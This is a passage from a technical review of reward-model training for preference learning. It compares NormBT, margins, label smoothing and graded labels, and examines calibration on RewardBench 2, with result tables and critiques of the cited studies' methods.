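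The BT loss is supposed to correct a reward model in proportion to its mistake. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, point out that a second factor affects the size of each correction. Let h be a response's representation, the list of numbers that the final layer combines into a score. If d is the score gap in favour of the chosen response, the gradient for the final layer has length

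$$\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\|h_w-h_l\|$$

The first factor is the prediction error and the second is the distance between the two representations. They derive an upper bound of the same form for the rest of the network, assuming that similar representations respond similarly to changes in the parameters.

Suppose two pairs of responses each have tied scores, but the representations are 1 unit apart in one pair and 10 in the other. The model is equally wrong about both pairs, but the gradients have lengths of 0.5 and 5. On RewardBench, Xie and colleagues found that among pairs with similar score gaps, gradients were larger when the representations were farther apart. Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Many of them contain a working program and a copy with one small error, which the model represents almost identically.

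The proposed fix, NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by μ/‖h_w − h_l‖, where μ is a running average of the distances. In the example, with μ = 5.5, both gradients have a length of 2.75. This evens out the size of the parameter updates but not their effect on the scores. An update to the final layer changes a pair's score gap in proportion to the gradient's length times the distance, so the more distant pair's gap still changes 10 times as much as the other pair's, compared with 100 times as much under the plain BT loss.

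The tests used 80,000 pairs from either Unified-Feedback or Skywork, and the table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Base model and data | BT, average | NormBT, average | BT, Reasoning | NormBT, Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.2 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 74.7 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
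| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

The paper lists the BT average in the second row as 75.2, but BT's four category scores in that row average 74.7. Xie and colleagues also trained each method with five random seeds on 40,000 pairs, a check most of these studies lack. NormBT gained 1.5 points on average (±0.6) and 5.2 points on Reasoning (±2.1), and it changed the other categories by about half a point or less. It also chose better responses in best-of-N with up to 402 candidates, as judged by a 7-billion-parameter model.

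These results are not evidence against likelihood as a training goal. The distance factor comes from differentiating the score gap, so the hinge and sigmoid losses have it too. NormBT's weight is also the same whichever response the annotator chose, so it doesn't change the best gap for each pair, only which pairs a limited model learns well in limited training.

The gains on very similar responses do not contradict the simulations of Sun and colleagues, where labels on close pairs were nearly random and of little use for training the reward model. Those pairs had similar true rewards, while a working program and a broken one have similar text but very different value, so the label is reliable. For two near-identical chat answers, the label may be little better than random, and NormBT would then amplify noise. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk for noisy data and near-duplicates.

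### Mixed results for margins and label smoothing

Margins and weights based on annotators' ratings date back to *Llama 2* in 2023 and the HelpSteer2 project in 2024. They have since become standard baselines, as has label smoothing, which *Skywork-Reward* used in 2024. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the chosen response with a lower value such as 0.9. With a target of 0.9, the best reward gap for a pair with one label is ln 9, or about 2.2, instead of infinity. On average, this has the same effect as flipping 10% of the labels at random.

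The table compares these methods with the plain BT loss. The role-play rows show pair accuracy on that study's own test, and the other rows show average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Study and training data | Plain BT | Margin | Weight | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, Gemma 2B, 80,000 pairs | 72.2 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B, 80,000 pairs | 74.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
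| Zhang and colleagues, Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | 68.2 | 70.2 | – | 70.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | 64.2 | 66.1 | – | 61.1 |
| Role-play data, Qwen2.5 7B | 70.4 | – | 71.0 | – |
| Role-play and general data, Qwen2.5 7B | 73.8 | – | 75.3 | – |

Weights helped by 0.1 to 1.5 points in all four comparisons. A margin helped by about 2 points in one study and hurt slightly in the other, even though both used Gemma 2B and data from Unified-Feedback. Label smoothing helped with 400,000 pairs but hurt with 40,000.

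The plain BT results differ from each other more than the results of different losses do. Xie and colleagues searched extensively for the best learning rate, and their BT model scored 72.2 with 80,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues took their baselines from earlier work, where BT training on 400,000 pairs scored 68.2. Their joint method used five times as many pairs as Xie and colleagues, plus 240,000 rated responses, but scored 72.8, only 0.6 points above the tuned BT model. Much of the apparent effect of the loss may therefore come from differences in tuning. The same doubt applies to the simulations of Sun and colleagues, who did not tune their BT network.

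RewardBench is also a poor test of margins, because accuracy does not show whether the wider gaps that margins produce are closer to the truth. Some developers have stopped using most of the ratings they collect. Liu and colleagues, who proposed turning grades such as "slightly better" into target probabilities, report that the Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, treated the top two as the same, and discarded comparisons with the other two.

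### Graded labels

Liu and colleagues prove that training with graded labels gives a Rademacher complexity no higher than training with binary labels, provided that the grades for a pair average to the true choice probability. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise, and it appears in bounds on the difference between training and test loss. The proof treats each binary label as the result of tossing a coin weighted by the grade. Because the BT loss is linear in the label, averaging it over the tosses gives the loss on the grade. The best fit to an average can't exceed the average of the best fits, so replacing binary labels with grades can't increase the complexity. The proof also covers a version of the hinge loss. The theorem only tightens an upper bound on overfitting error, which is weaker evidence than a lower bound would be.

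The experiments used real prompts and responses from the Skywork data, but simulated preference labels. A 27-billion-parameter reward model estimated the probability that one response in each pair would be preferred to the other. The smaller reward models learned from the exact probability, from that probability rounded at random to five or three levels, or from a binary label drawn with that probability. The table shows average accuracy over five runs on held-out Skywork pairs and on RewardBench.

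| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B, held-out | Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2 2B, held-out | Gemma 2 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Binary | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |

Most of the gain on RewardBench came from allowing ties, the only difference between binary and three-level labels. This fits the simulated results in which noisier labels slow learning. The binary labels contained random errors that the exact probabilities did not, so the gain doesn't show that training a reward model requires the size of each preference. A fairer control would use noise-free binary labels that favor whichever response the 27-billion-parameter model scored higher. The way the grades were generated also guaranteed that they met the theorem's condition, which human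 grades may not meet.

A second experiment separates order from probability more clearly. Liu and colleagues trained on 32,768 pairs and varied the share labelled as ties, which have a target probability of 0.5. They then measured BT loss on held-out pairs, with the large model's probabilities as the targets. A model that predicts 0.5 for every pair has a loss of 0.69.

| Share of ties | Llama, loss | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, loss | Gemma, RewardBench |
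|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 | 76.6 | 6.48 | 83.2 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 76.7 | 0.60 | 84.9 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 75.5 | 0.58 | 82.8 |
| 75% | 0.53 | 77.5 | 0.61 | 82.4 |

Without ties, both reward models ordered more than 92% of held-out pairs correctly, but their probabilities were worse than predicting 0.5 every time because their score gaps had grown far too large. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties corrected most of this problem and hardly changed how the models ordered pairs, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference.

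### Calibration on RewardBench 2

BT training is meant to produce calibrated probabilities, and Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested this on public reward models trained with the BT loss. They used RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses and, outside one category that they excluded, a single correct one. An extension of the BT model to several options gives the probability that response i is best:

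$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{r_j}}$$

The appendix formula divides the raw scores without exponentiating them. If the paper's code did the same, adding a constant to all scores would change the results, even though it doesn't change the preference probabilities under the BT model.

Thies and colleagues sorted all predicted probabilities into ten bins and compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of responses that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Models with lower errors tended to rank higher on the leaderboard. The link was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. They suggest that confidence is a worse guide in mathematics because a small slip can make a whole answer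 wrong.

Some of this correlation follows from the measure itself. A model with very large score gaps gives one response a probability near 1 and the others near 0. If it picks the correct response with frequency a, its calibration error is (1 − a)/2, which is 0.15 at 70% accuracy and 0.05 at 90%. Very overconfident models therefore rank in the same order on calibration as on accuracy. At the other extreme, a model that gives all four responses the same score has a calibration error of zero, as it would on pairs.

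The test also changes the prediction target, because the BT loss trains a reward model to predict how often annotators choose a response, while RewardBench 2 records which response is correct. If 70% of annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to the correct one, a reward model that predicts exactly 70% is calibrated to its annotators but looks badly calibrated on the benchmark.

Pairwise training might not give the right probabilities even when they are judged against annotators' own top choices. In the earlier example with three groups of annotators, 60% rank A first, 30% rank B first and 10% rank C first, but the BT scores fitted to their pairwise choices give 40%, 46% and 14%. Thies and colleagues prove more generally that calibration on pairs does not guarantee calibration on the top choice.

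Their study covers only BT-trained models, so it can't show whether another objective would do better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports calibration errors on RewardBench of 10.6% for its method and 5.2% with grades added, but its 26.7% baseline is the original Qwen2.5 model without reward training. The paper also measures calibration against quality grades that GPT-4o and people verified. Checking predicted choice probabilities directly would require many annotators to judge the same pair, which neither study did.
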